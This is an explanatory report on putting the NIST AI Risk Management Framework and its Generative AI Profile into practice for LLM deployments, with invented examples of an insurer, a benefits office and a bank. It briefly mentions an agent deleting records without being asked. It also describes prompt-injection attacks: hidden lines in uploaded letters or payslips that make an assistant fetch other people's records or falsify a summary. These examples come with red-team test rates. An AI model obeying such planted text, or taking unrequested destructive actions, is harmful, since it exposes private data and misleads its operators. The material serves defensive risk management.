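# Operationalising the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for large language model deployments

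## The framework, its generative AI profile and the parts of an LLM deployment

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 in January 2023. In July 2024 it added a companion, the Generative AI Profile, for systems that produce text, images and other content. These include large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, search files, write code and carry out tasks. Both documents describe results that an organisation should achieve. The organisation decides how to achieve them, including which tests to run, what limits to set and who has the authority to stop a failing system.

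NIST is the national measurement laboratory of the United States and part of the Department of Commerce. It develops standards, guidelines and tests, but it cannot license organisations or fine those that ignore its work. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, the 2023 testimony to Congress by Elham Tabassi, who then led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, describes it as a "non-regulatory agency". Congress asked NIST for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but the Act did not require companies to use it. According to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in NIST's online resource centre, the agency developed the text over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

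*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares NIST's framework with the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, which both have more formal force. The AI Act is binding law. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and accredited bodies certify organisations that meet it. NIST's framework is neither law nor a basis for certification, although some laws and agencies refer to it, which gives it weight.

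### Functions, subcategories and profiles

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining them. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An LLM assistant on a health insurer's website, which answers members' questions about what their plans cover, can illustrate how these functions apply.

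Govern covers policies, the division of responsibility, staff training, the inventory of AI systems and dealings with suppliers across the whole organisation. The insurer names the executive who is accountable for the assistant, adds the assistant to its inventory, and plans what staff will do if the model's supplier has an outage.

Map establishes the context. The insurer writes down that the assistant explains coverage and does not decide claims, that some members will use it while ill or distressed, and that a wrong answer could lead a member to put off treatment. The insurer should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the assistant.

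The Measure function covers testing before release and during operation. The insurer might ask the assistant several hundred real questions with known answers, count the false statements in its replies, and report that count with a margin of error.

In the Manage function, somebody acts on the results. NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. If the assistant often made errors about exclusions in the tests, the insurer could send all questions about exclusions to staff, record the remaining risk, and give a named person the authority to switch the assistant off.

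The functions overlap in time. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern, continue to Map, and then work on Measure or Manage, returning to earlier work as the system and its uses change. The functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is an outcome, usually described in one or two sentences. GOVERN 1.6, for example, calls for an inventory of AI systems with resources to maintain it. An organisation may adopt all 72 subcategories or choose among them.

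Many of the 22 Measure subcategories follow NIST's list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job, consistently, under the conditions of actual use;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people can find out what the system did and who answers for it;
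- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a condition for the other six characteristics. The characteristics can conflict. For example, full records of every conversation would help the insurer explain an error but would also create a store of members' medical details. NIST notes that analysis can show the extent of such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake.

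Two kinds of supporting document help organisations apply the outcomes. The Playbook is an online collection of suggested actions for the subcategories and, like the framework, is voluntary. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. A hiring profile, for instance, would select and interpret the outcomes for recruitment software. An organisation can also write profiles of its current and target practice, and plan its work from the difference. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, and NIST gave the use of large language models as an example in January 2023. NIST prescribes no template for profiles.

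### The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

The best-known cross-sectoral profile is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. President Biden had ordered it in an executive order of 2023. Some 1,000 volunteers joined the working group that helped NIST prepare it, according to Tabassi. The document defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and Dhiman counts more than 200 suggested actions in response, each tied to one of the four functions. The risks, in NIST's order, are these:

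1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024 NIST cited studies in which LLMs helped little beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies concern models that are now more than two years old.
2. Confabulation: false or self-contradictory content that a model presents with confidence. Almost every deployer faces it. NIST traces it to the way the models work, since the prediction of likely words yields true and false sentences by the same process. It singles out long answers and specialist subjects.
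3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime. Any assistant open to the public may meet a user in crisis.
4. Data privacy: leaks or misuse of personal data, including the re-identification of people in anonymised records. A deployer's exposure grows with every customer file the system can read.
5. Environmental impacts: harm from the heavy use of computing power in training and operation.
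6. Harmful bias or homogenisation: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike. If the insurer tests its assistant only in English, it may serve other members badly without noticing.
7. Human-AI configuration: people rely on a system too much, reject it without good reason, treat it as a person or become attached to it. This matters wherever a human reviewer is supposed to catch the errors.
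8. Information integrity: cheap production of content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, up to large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: help for attackers, and new openings for attacks on the AI system itself. The openings concern deployers most. They include prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its operator did not give.
10. Intellectual property: unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets.
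11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content: in particular synthetic sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who did not consent.
12. Value chain and component integration: parts from outside suppliers that the organisation cannot trace or has not vetted. A company that rents its model from a developer carries this risk from the first day.

The list is limited by how NIST made it. NIST included only risks with empirical evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. Most of the suggested actions address governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, because the working group concentrated on those four topics. None of the twelve definitions describes a model that takes a harmful action nobody asked for, such as deleting records during a routine task. Few deployers had given LLMs the means to do so in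 2024, but many had by 2026, and Dhiman sees a widening gap between AI agents and all three instruments in the comparison.

### Where the documents stand in December 2026

The White House rescinded the 2023 executive order in January 2025, but the framework remained available as voluntary guidance. NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. In version 1.0, this instruction most directly affects the category GOVERN 3, which prioritises workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST extends the change to the Profile, the definition of information integrity, which mentions misinformation campaigns, would also need rewording.

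During 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 was being revised. On 7 April the agency released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to direct operators to specific risk management practices. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment. The illustration beside the announcement shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which suggests that the new version keeps these four functions.

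NIST presents the draft of version 2.0 as the successor to version 1.0. NIST's own pages show no version 1.1, although several websites report one. Under the numbering rule NIST set in 2023, the first number changes only with a major revision and covers the companion documents as well as the framework, so the Generative AI Profile belongs with version 1.0. Until NIST issues a final text, version 1.0 and the 2024 Profile remain the finished documents, and subcategory numbers such as MEASURE 2.7 refer to version 1.0.

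"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence" in NIST's vocabulary in autumn 2026. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 25 August, still used the old term, but by 30 September the agency's topic page on AI, first published in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). Philosophers and AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but NIST uses its term much more broadly. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on "SI systems", with nearly the same title as a draft it had issued by 2023 in its AI series. Other agencies have also adopted the term. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, applies it to systems for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. A deployer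 can read "SI" in these documents as "AI".

### The parts of a deployment and where failures enter

A member of the public who uses the insurer's assistant deals with a system that is mostly ordinary software, and the model is one part of it. When people talk about the risk of an LLM, they often mean the model alone.

The member types a question. The insurer's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits, then searches the insurer's files and adds relevant passages. It sends all this text over the internet to a model hosted by its developer or a cloud company. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a claim. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. People commonly call a system an agent when it works through many such rounds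 with little supervision. Filters, which may be simple rules or smaller models, check the inputs and outputs, and a log records the activity.

| Part | How failures enter | Related risks in the Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | It produces false or biased text; the developer updates it and its behaviour shifts | Confabulation; harmful bias; value chain |
| System prompt | The instructions miss a case or conflict; users persuade the model to reveal or ignore them | Information security; dangerous content |
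| Retrieved documents | A file is out of date; the search returns files the user has no right to see; an outsider plants instructions in a file | Confabulation; data privacy; information security |
| Tools | A mistaken request becomes a mistaken action; broad permissions enlarge the damage | Information security |
| Filters | They miss harmful text in an unfamiliar form, or block legitimate questions | Dangerous content; abusive content |
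| Users | They act on false answers, paste in confidential data or attempt misuse | Human-AI configuration; data privacy |
| Logs | Gaps hide the cause of an incident; complete logs hold sensitive data | Data privacy; value chain |

Serious failures often involve several parts of a deployment at once. The system prompt, retrieved passages, tool results and user's words all reach the model as one stretch of text. Markers separate the pieces, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but nothing enforces that priority the way an operating system enforces file permissions. Suppose a member uploads a letter with a hidden line telling the assistant to fetch another member's records. The line does harm only if the model obeys it, the lookup tool accepts requests about other members, and the output filter lets the answer through. Testing the model alone would cover only the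 first condition. The insurer could remove the second, whichever model the assistant uses, by limiting the tool to the logged-in user's records.

Different organisations are responsible for different parts of an LLM deployment. NIST observed in 2023 that a developer may measure risk by methods that do not match the deployer's, or may not disclose them. Developers often do not know how customers will use their systems. The problem was still open three years later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported on a meeting in May, with more than 400 participants, about attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The tasks it set for future work included collecting evidence and dividing responsibilities more clearly among model developers, deployers and users.

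### What one subcategory leaves open

Prompt injection falls under MEASURE 2.7, which reads, without its cross-reference to the Map function, "AI system security and resilience ... are evaluated and documented." The sentence doesn't specify who should do the evaluating, and it contains no number or date. The insurer's staff have to settle four things before they can act on it.

The obvious metric for prompt injection is the share of attempts that succeed, but its value depends on which attacks the testers try and how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that fails on 1% of single attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure, so the figure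 for a determined attacker may be higher. An evaluation of this assistant could document either the 1% or the 63% figure and satisfy the wording of MEASURE 2.7.

The next step is to set a threshold. A 1% rate might be tolerable for an assistant that only quotes public plan documents, but intolerable for one that can open medical records. Tabassi told Congress that the tolerance for error drops as the potential impact rises, but that statement doesn't provide a figure. The framework comes closest to setting a limit in MEASURE 2.6, under which the remaining safety risk must not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines that tolerance itself.

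GOVERN 2.1 calls for clear, documented roles but does not assign them, so the organisation has to choose an owner. The security team understands attacks, the product team controls the system prompt and the tools, and only the model's developer can retrain it. The organisation also has to decide how often to test. NIST calls for tests before deployment and regularly in operation, and GOVERN 1.5 leaves the interval for reviewing the risk management process to the organisation. With yearly tests, a model updated in the second month would run untested for about ten months.

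NIST left some of this blank on purpose. It wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, holds that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use, and calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds. The metric is also blank because the field lacks agreed, verifiable methods for measuring AI risk, a difficulty NIST acknowledged. MEASURE 1.1 allows for risks that an organisation cannot measure, provided it documents them. In 2023 NIST also had no evidence that organisations which follow the framework end up with more trustworthy systems, and it listed evaluating the framework's effectiveness as a future activity.

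## The case for letting each organisation write its own procedure

NIST leaves methods to each organisation because the harm from a model depends on where people use it. A public benefits office could use the same hosted LLM to shorten staff newsletters and to explain who qualifies for food assistance. An error in a newsletter is a nuisance, but a family given the wrong income limit can miss a month of support. A single error limit would be too strict for the newsletters or too loose for the eligibility explanations. NIST also expects the acceptable level of risk to change as systems, policies and norms change.

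Organisations also differ in their resources. NIST warns against trying to eliminate every risk, which can divert staff time from grave failures to trivial ones. *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI*, the research group GovAI's response to the 2024 draft, observed that some AI developers did not yet have an internal audit function or risk tolerance levels. It asked NIST to sort the suggested actions by the maturity of the organisation, since a newcomer cannot start with the practices a large bank already has in place.

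Prescribed methods would also become outdated. NIST cautions that people can oversimplify or game a measurement, and that a metric may hide differences between affected groups. If a rule named one test for confabulation, developers could train their models to pass it, and deployers would have to wait for a new rule before they could rely on a better test.

An organisation's freedom to write its own procedure has limits. Where a law, a regulator or a profession has already set criteria for acceptable risk, NIST tells organisations to follow them. They should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves only where no such criteria exist. A benefits office, for example, already works under rules on confidentiality, written notice and appeal, so its procedure for an AI assistant would start from those. NIST also holds that when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic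 risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

In its slides for *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, NIST describes earlier collections of AI principles as "too high-level for implementers" and offers the framework as a way to turn principles into targets and actions. The slides' examples of users range from a bank that checks new customers by facial recognition to a city government with one approach for all its AI tools.

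*GAF-GUARD* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues at IBM, 2025) compares three industry studies of the risks of generative AI in software development, by McKinsey, the Mindforge consortium, and UK Finance with Accenture. Six risks appear on all three lists, including data leakage, security threats and copyright infringement. Only Mindforge listed hallucination, and only UK Finance listed environmental impact. The paper attributes such differences to the needs of particular users and uses. But all three studies covered the same activity, so the lists may differ simply because different people wrote them. An organisation that writes its own list could omit a serious risk in the same way, which is a good reason to start from a common list such as the Generative AI Profile.

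### Eight steps from inventory to withdrawal

An organisation can put the subcategories it needs in order, so that each step produces a written result for the next, even though the framework is not a checklist.

| Step | Written result | Main subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the system to the inventory | Inventory record | GOVERN 1.6 |
| 2. Describe purpose, users and foreseeable misuse | Statement of use | MAP 1.1, MAP 3.5 |
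| 3. Select risks from the Generative AI Profile | List of risks kept and dropped, with reasons | MAP 4.1, MAP 5.1 |
| 4. Write an entry for each risk | Risk register | MAP 5.1, MANAGE 1.2 |
| 5. Set tolerances | Signed limits | MAP 1.5 |
| 6. Choose tests and safeguards | Test report; list of safeguards | MEASURE 2.3, 2.7 and 2.10; MANAGE 1.3 |
| 7. Decide whether to release | Signed decision; statement of remaining risk | MANAGE 1.1, MANAGE 1.4 |
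| 8. Set review dates and triggers for withdrawal | Calendar; stopping rules | GOVERN 1.5, MANAGE 2.4 |

Suppose a county benefits office plans an assistant for its 50 caseworkers, who interview people applying for food, housing and disability support. The assistant searches the policy manuals, sends the relevant passages to a hosted LLM and shows the caseworker the answer. It can also look up case files and summarise documents that applicants upload, such as payslips. The office and all its numbers are invented.

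For the inventory, the office records the model's name and version, how the office connects to it, the personal data the system can access, any known faults and the staff who oversee the system. NIST suggests these items in the Generative AI Profile, along with a written rule on exemptions for generative AI built into other software. Without such a rule, staff may not know whether the drafting feature in the office's word processor belongs in the inventory.

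According to the statement of use, the assistant explains rules to trained caseworkers, who decide claims, and applicants never use it directly. The statement also describes human oversight, in which the caseworker opens the manual passage behind an answer before giving advice. NIST asks organisations to consider foreseeable misuse, and the office identifies several kinds. A hurried caseworker might paste an answer into a refusal letter without checking it. An employee might look up a neighbour. An applicant, or a landlord who fills in a form for one, might hide instructions in a document.

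Next, the office goes through the Profile's twelve risks and keeps six: confabulation, data privacy, information security, harmful bias, human-AI configuration and the value chain. It drops the others, including weapons information and synthetic sexual images, because caseworkers have little reason to seek such material at work. It records this reason because opening the assistant to the public would invalidate it. The Profile does not cover harmful actions that an assistant takes without being asked, so the office adds its own rule that the assistant may read case files but never change them.

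The office then opens a risk register, a list with one entry for each risk. Each entry describes what could happen, how often and how badly, and how much of it the office will accept. It also names the safeguard, the person responsible and the event that would make the office stop. The likelihoods start as guesses, which the office replaces as evidence arrives.

The director sets the tolerances before anyone runs a test. NIST notes that a system meant to support or replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison. In an audit of past interviews, caseworkers without the assistant gave wrong advice on about 1 in 250 eligibility questions. The director sets the assistant's error limit at 1 in 500, because a single flaw in a shared assistant can recur in many interviews.

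The Profile offers the least help with this decision. It lists no suggested actions for MAP 1.5 (tolerances), MANAGE 1.1 (release) or MANAGE 1.2 (priorities). The closest advice is under GOVERN 1.3, which includes setting minimum performance thresholds for approving a release and reassessing tolerances where severe harm could occur.

### Tests, and three register entries

MEASURE 2.3 calls for tests in conditions similar to actual use. Two senior caseworkers take 400 eligibility questions from past interviews and agree on the right answers. The assistant gets 8 wrong, or 2%. The testers then run practice interviews in which they mix 50 wrong answers with correct ones, and the caseworkers miss 10 of the 50, or 20%. Wrong advice would therefore reach applicants on 2% × 20% = 0.4% of questions, or 1 in 250. That equals the staff's error rate without the assistant and is twice the director's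 limit.

Five of the eight errors concern self-employment or immigration status. The office blocks both topics, sends those questions to a specialist and tests the assistant on the remaining topics with 320 new questions. It gets three wrong (0.94%), so about 1 question in 530 would now end in wrong advice. The system passes, though an error rate based on three errors is very uncertain.

For privacy and security, NIST suggests red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. The office's testers run 600 lookups on fictional files, many of them for people who share a name, and none returns the wrong person's details. They also hide instructions in 200 sample documents, and in six of the documents (3%) the instructions change the assistant's summary.

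By the time of the release decision, three of the six entries look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| | Confabulated eligibility advice | Leaked personal data | Prompt injection through an uploaded document |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen | The assistant states an income limit that the manual does not contain, and the caseworker repeats it | An answer includes details from another household's file, and the caseworker passes them on | Hidden text in a payslip makes the assistant report an income as verified |
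| Likelihood | About 39 times a year: 400 questions a week × 0.94% wrong × 20% unnoticed × 52 weeks | About once in 4 years | About once in 3 years: 10 hostile documents a year × 3% success |
| Impact | Moderate: a family loses a month of support or has to repay money | High: an address could reach a violent former partner | Moderate: the office pays the wrong amount on one case |
| Tolerance | Wrong advice on at most 1 in 500 eligibility questions | One leak in 3 years; none from files with protected addresses | One success in 2 years, confined to one case |
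| Safeguard | Two blocked topics; a manual passage with every answer, which the caseworker has to open | Lookup by case number, for the caseworker's own cases only; no access to files with protected addresses | No lookups while a document is open; the caseworker checks income against the original |
| Owner | Head of eligibility policy | Privacy officer | Security manager |
| Stopping rule | Turn off eligibility answers if reviewers find 4 or more errors in any batch of 100 | Turn off lookups after one confirmed leak, or if the assistant retrieves a protected address | Turn off uploads after one confirmed success in operation, or if over 5% of attacks succeed in a quarterly test |

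The three likelihoods are not equally reliable. The figure for wrong advice comes from tests. The figure for leaked data comes from the record of the office's existing case software, because 600 lookups are too few to establish the rate of an event that happens once in four years. The figure for prompt injection depends on a guess about how many people will try it. A good register includes these differences so that a reviewer knows which number to question first.

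The entries also combine different responses to risk. The office reduces the risk of wrong advice by blocking two topics, and accepts the remaining risk. It avoids the worst kind of leak by giving the assistant no access to protected addresses.

### Release, review and withdrawal

Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead. The director, who approves the release, receives the test report directly, as NIST suggests. MANAGE 2.1 adds a comparison with alternatives that use no AI. In the office's trial, caseworkers take six minutes to find a rule with an ordinary search tool and two minutes with the assistant. The director approves the assistant for 10 caseworkers for eight weeks. At that scale, wrong advice is expected to reach an applicant about once every seven weeks. The office records this as residual risk,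 the risk that remains after safeguards, and tells the caseworkers about it. It also tells applicants how to ask for a second check of any advice, which supports MEASURE 3.3, on reporting problems and appealing outcomes.

The office reviews the whole register after eight weeks and every three months after that. It also repeats the relevant tests when the supplier changes the model, a new edition of the manual appears, or somebody proposes a new tool for the assistant.

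MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for shutting down a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST suggests setting specific shutdown criteria tied to the organisation's risk tolerance and giving staff a way to report incidents to the person in charge of risk. Each of the office's stopping rules turns off one function, so caseworkers keep the manual search if there is a leak through the lookup tool. The duty manager can apply the rules without asking the director. False alarms should be rare, since at an error rate of 0.94%, chance alone would produce four or more errors in about 1.5% of batches of 100. If the whole assistant goes down, caseworkers return to the ordinary search tool, and the office rehearses this twice a year.

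### Published attempts to fill in the method

Few organisations will want to create scales, test lists and forms from scratch. *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (Hall and Atherton, 2024) offers templates for much of this work. The templates follow the 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile, and NIST lists Patrick Hall as a co-author of the final version.

The templates begin with kinds of harm to an organisation's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. They list plain questions for each of nine risks, such as how likely the system's outputs are to contain errors and what would follow if they did. The user then rates impact and likelihood on five-level scales. Moderate impact includes significant financial loss or significant harm to people, while high impact extends to loss of life. A matrix combines the two ratings into five tiers, with Tier 1 the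 most serious. Hall and Atherton adapted the scales and the matrix from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessment for information systems.

| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: over 100 incidents a year | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| High: 10 to 100 a year | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
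| Moderate: 1 to 10 a year | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Low: between once a year and once in 10 years | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 |
| Very low: less than once in 10 years | Tier 5 | Tier 5 | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |

In the benefits office, wrong eligibility advice has high likelihood and moderate impact, so it is Tier 3. Leaked data and prompt injection are both Tier 4.

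The amount of testing rises with the risk. For low-risk systems, Hall and Atherton recommend only automated model tests, and list dozens of public test suites. Medium-risk systems also need red-teaming, for which the templates describe about twenty prompting strategies, including role-play, disguised text and questions with a false premise. A tester at the benefits office might ask which form students use to claim their exemption when the manual contains no such exemption. Only high-risk systems also need structured experiments and human feedback, which saves staff time for the cases that matter most.

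But if the benefits office treats Tier 3 as medium risk, it would skip the practice interviews, which supplied the estimate that caseworkers miss a fifth of the wrong answers. Without that estimate, it could not compare the assistant with the director's limit. Hall and Atherton themselves caution that model tests are often ineffective for risks in the way people use a system, and cannot settle whether a risk exists in the real world. An organisation that relies on human reviewers as a safeguard therefore has reason to test the reviewers, whatever the tier.

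Hall and Atherton also say that their templates lack the policy language needed to join the pieces into a complete governance document. The templates also lack a method for estimating business losses, such as lost money, from test and red-teaming results.

GAF-Guard, by Tirupathi and colleagues, automates other parts of the procedure. A central program passes work between a group of LLM agents. The user describes the planned use in a sentence or two. One agent uses that description to answer a standard questionnaire, with questions about the system's task and intended users. Another derives a list of risks from the answers, using a library that draws on several catalogues, including NIST's framework. A person can correct both the answers and the risks. Once the application is running, further agents check prompts and responses for the selected risks and watch for drift, which here means users'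 prompts straying from the intended subject. Another agent notifies the user of any violation.

Tirupathi and colleagues tested the drift monitor on synthetic prompts, some about software development and some not. The best version, in which an LLM scored each prompt for relevance, classified 86% correctly. A version with examples generated for the specific use reached 83%, and one with fixed examples reached 66%. When they simply asked an LLM whether a prompt was relevant, it accepted every prompt.

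They also tested the whole workflow on a customer-complaints case, with 10 recorded sequences of agent and user responses. An LLM judge compared these with reference versions the researchers had prepared by hand. The success rate was 0.92 for a single run and 0.87 for succeeding in all three of three runs. If failures occurred at random, the chance of three successes would be 0.92³, or about 0.78. The higher figure suggests that failures clustered in the same few sequences. Ten sequences are too few for a firm estimate of reliability, and the researchers did not test the system in a working organisation.

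For the benefits office, GAF-Guard could draft the statement of use and the list of risks. Its drift monitor would flag a caseworker's request for holiday tips, but not a false income limit given in answer to an on-topic question. The separate risk detector would have to catch that error. The system does not assess how severe a risk is. Tirupathi and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds every risk, and they see this as a particular problem where no human gives feedback. The director would still have to set the tolerances and decide on the release.

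### Multiplied scores

In many risk registers, the organisation scores each risk by multiplying a number for likelihood by a number for impact. The usual objection is that the levels of likelihood and impact are ordinal. They show which risk is higher but not by how much, so the numbers assigned to them are arbitrary, and so is the ranking that multiplication produces.

Spelling mistakes in the assistant's answers are a risk with very high likelihood and low impact. Out-of-date advice on deadlines is a risk with moderate likelihood and moderate impact. An organisation could number the five levels from 1 to 5 or use the points in Hall and Atherton's templates (0, 2, 5, 8 and 10). Both scales keep the levels in the same order.

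| Risk | Score with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Out-of-date deadlines | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

Spelling mistakes rank first under one numbering and deadlines under the other, although the risks are the same. The zero also means that a catastrophe that happens less than once in ten years would score 0 × 10 = 0, the same as a trivial event. Hall and Atherton avoid both problems by using the matrix instead of multiplying. It places such a catastrophe and the spelling mistakes in Tier 4, and the deadlines in Tier 3.

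A matrix still discards information. Before the office blocked two topics, it could expect 104 cases of wrong advice a year, which counts as very high likelihood. Afterwards it could expect 39, which counts as high. Both give Tier 3, so cutting the expected cases by more than 60% doesn't change the tier. The top level also has no upper limit. A chatbot with 20 million conversations a year would exceed 100 incidents if it made an error in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and it would get the same rating as a much worse system of the same size.

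The level descriptions can conflict. An incident that happens 12 times a year on average has high likelihood by the annual count. The same level is also described as a chance of over 80% within a month, but if such incidents occur at random, the chance of at least one in a given month is about 63%. Two careful analysts could therefore rate the same risk differently.

The office can avoid most of these problems by keeping real units in the register. It can then see without a score that a system with 1 wrong answer in 530 passes a limit of 1 in 500. Tiers remain useful for a first sorting, when no test results exist. The objection therefore applies to a common way of filling in the register, and an organisation that writes its own procedure can choose a better or worse one. Even an organisation that multiplies arbitrary numbers satisfies MANAGE 1.2, which calls for priorities based on impact,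 likelihood and available resources.

### A tolerance that suits the organisation

A harder problem is that the organisation sets the standard by which it judges itself. Suppose the director had set the limit at 1 in 200 after seeing the first test, which indicated wrong advice on 1 in 250 questions. The office could have released the assistant unchanged. MAP 1.5 would not have prevented this, since it reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The safety evaluation under MEASURE 2.6 would also have used the looser limit.

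The temptation exists because the office gains from shorter interviews, while applicants lose money when the advice is wrong. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and communities, and that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives.

NIST's text offers some protection by putting existing legal duties first, requiring risk tolerance to be reasonable, and treating severe harm as a reason to stop. MEASURE 1.3 also brings in experts who did not build the system, but they can be the organisation's own staff. It calls for consultation with users and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk can conclude that it needs to consult few people.

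A procedure can make a self-serving tolerance harder to hide. The benefits office dates and signs its limits before testing, and ties them to its staff's measured performance. It could also publish them, invite an applicants' group to comment, and require someone senior to the director to give a written reason before anyone loosens a limit after a failed test. These measures work best where someone outside the organisation can act on the information. Applicants to a public office can appeal decisions, and legislators can question its director. A private company with a consumer chatbot may face no outsiders with comparable powers, and NIST does not require it to show its tolerances to anyone.

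The strength of NIST's case therefore depends on who bears the harm. The case is convincing when an organisation mostly risks its own money, as with an internal tool that drafts newsletters, because it then has good reason to choose its limits carefully. The case is weaker for the benefits office, and weakest where the people at risk cannot see or challenge the limit.

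## The case for a fixed list of controls that can be audited

Security teams, auditors and supervisors have to judge systems that other people designed, which is hard when each organisation writes its own procedure. Suppose two banks both report that they have met MEASURE 2.7, NIST's outcome on security and resilience. One ran 300 test attacks on its assistant last week and kept the results, while the other held a meeting about security last year and filed the minutes. NIST's wording gives an auditor no clear basis for failing the second bank, and a supervisor who reads both reports cannot tell which assistant is safer. With a common list of controls, each a specific check with an owner and evidence to inspect, the auditor could fail the second bank and the supervisor could compare the two.

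A fixed list also helps small organisations. The benefits office in the previous section needed a director, senior caseworkers and testers to turn NIST's outcomes into a procedure. A credit union with one IT manager has no such team, but the manager can work through a list from top to bottom. Suppliers benefit too, because they can answer one set of questions instead of a new questionnaire from every customer.

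*AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (Watson, 2026) describes growing pressure on banks to prove that a system behaved as intended. Its main source, Nikhil Goel, is an engineer at a company that sells AI security tools, so he has a commercial interest. But he gives a good example of a control that can be audited. An AI agent that works for an employee should carry that employee's identity on every request, instead of holding a copy of all the employee's permissions. An auditor can then check in the log whether each request names an employee.

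### Turning MEASURE 2.7 into controls

A hypothetical regional bank has an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up transactions and opens disputes. MEASURE 2.7 calls for the bank to evaluate and document "security and resilience". No single test covers both, because an assistant that resists every attack may still become unavailable when the model's supplier has an outage. The bank therefore writes one control for security and another for resilience.

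The bank then replaces "evaluate" with an action that someone either did or did not do, and adds a pass mark. The control's owner must be able to stop a release, which rules out a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. Finally, the bank writes down how an outsider would check the control. People often skip this step, but it tends to expose vague wording in the other steps.

| | Security control | Resilience control |
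|---|---|---|
| Statement | Testers make 300 prompt-injection attempts on a copy of the assistant. Any success blocks the release or, if the change is already live, turns off the account tools | Staff disconnect the model and move customers to the telephone service within 15 minutes |
| Owner | Head of application security | Head of operations |
| Frequency | Before every release by the bank, and within five working days of a model change by the supplier | Twice a year |
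| Evidence | Dated log of every attempt, with the model version and result; signed release decision | Timed record of the exercise; list of faults and repairs |
| Audit test | Draw 10 changes from the bank's change records, match each to a complete log, and repeat 20 attempts | Watch one exercise, and confirm that staff repaired the faults from the last one |

The test uses 300 attempts because, if all of them fail, that is fair evidence that the true success rate is below 1%, at least for the kinds of attack tested. If 1% of attempts would succeed and each attempt is independent, the chance that 300 in a row fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts.

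The auditor also has to work out how many changes to sample. Suppose the assistant changed 20 times in a year and the team skipped the test after four of them. An auditor who draws five changes at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one untested change, and one who draws ten has a 96% chance. The sample must come from the bank's change records, because the security team's files would contain only the changes it tested.

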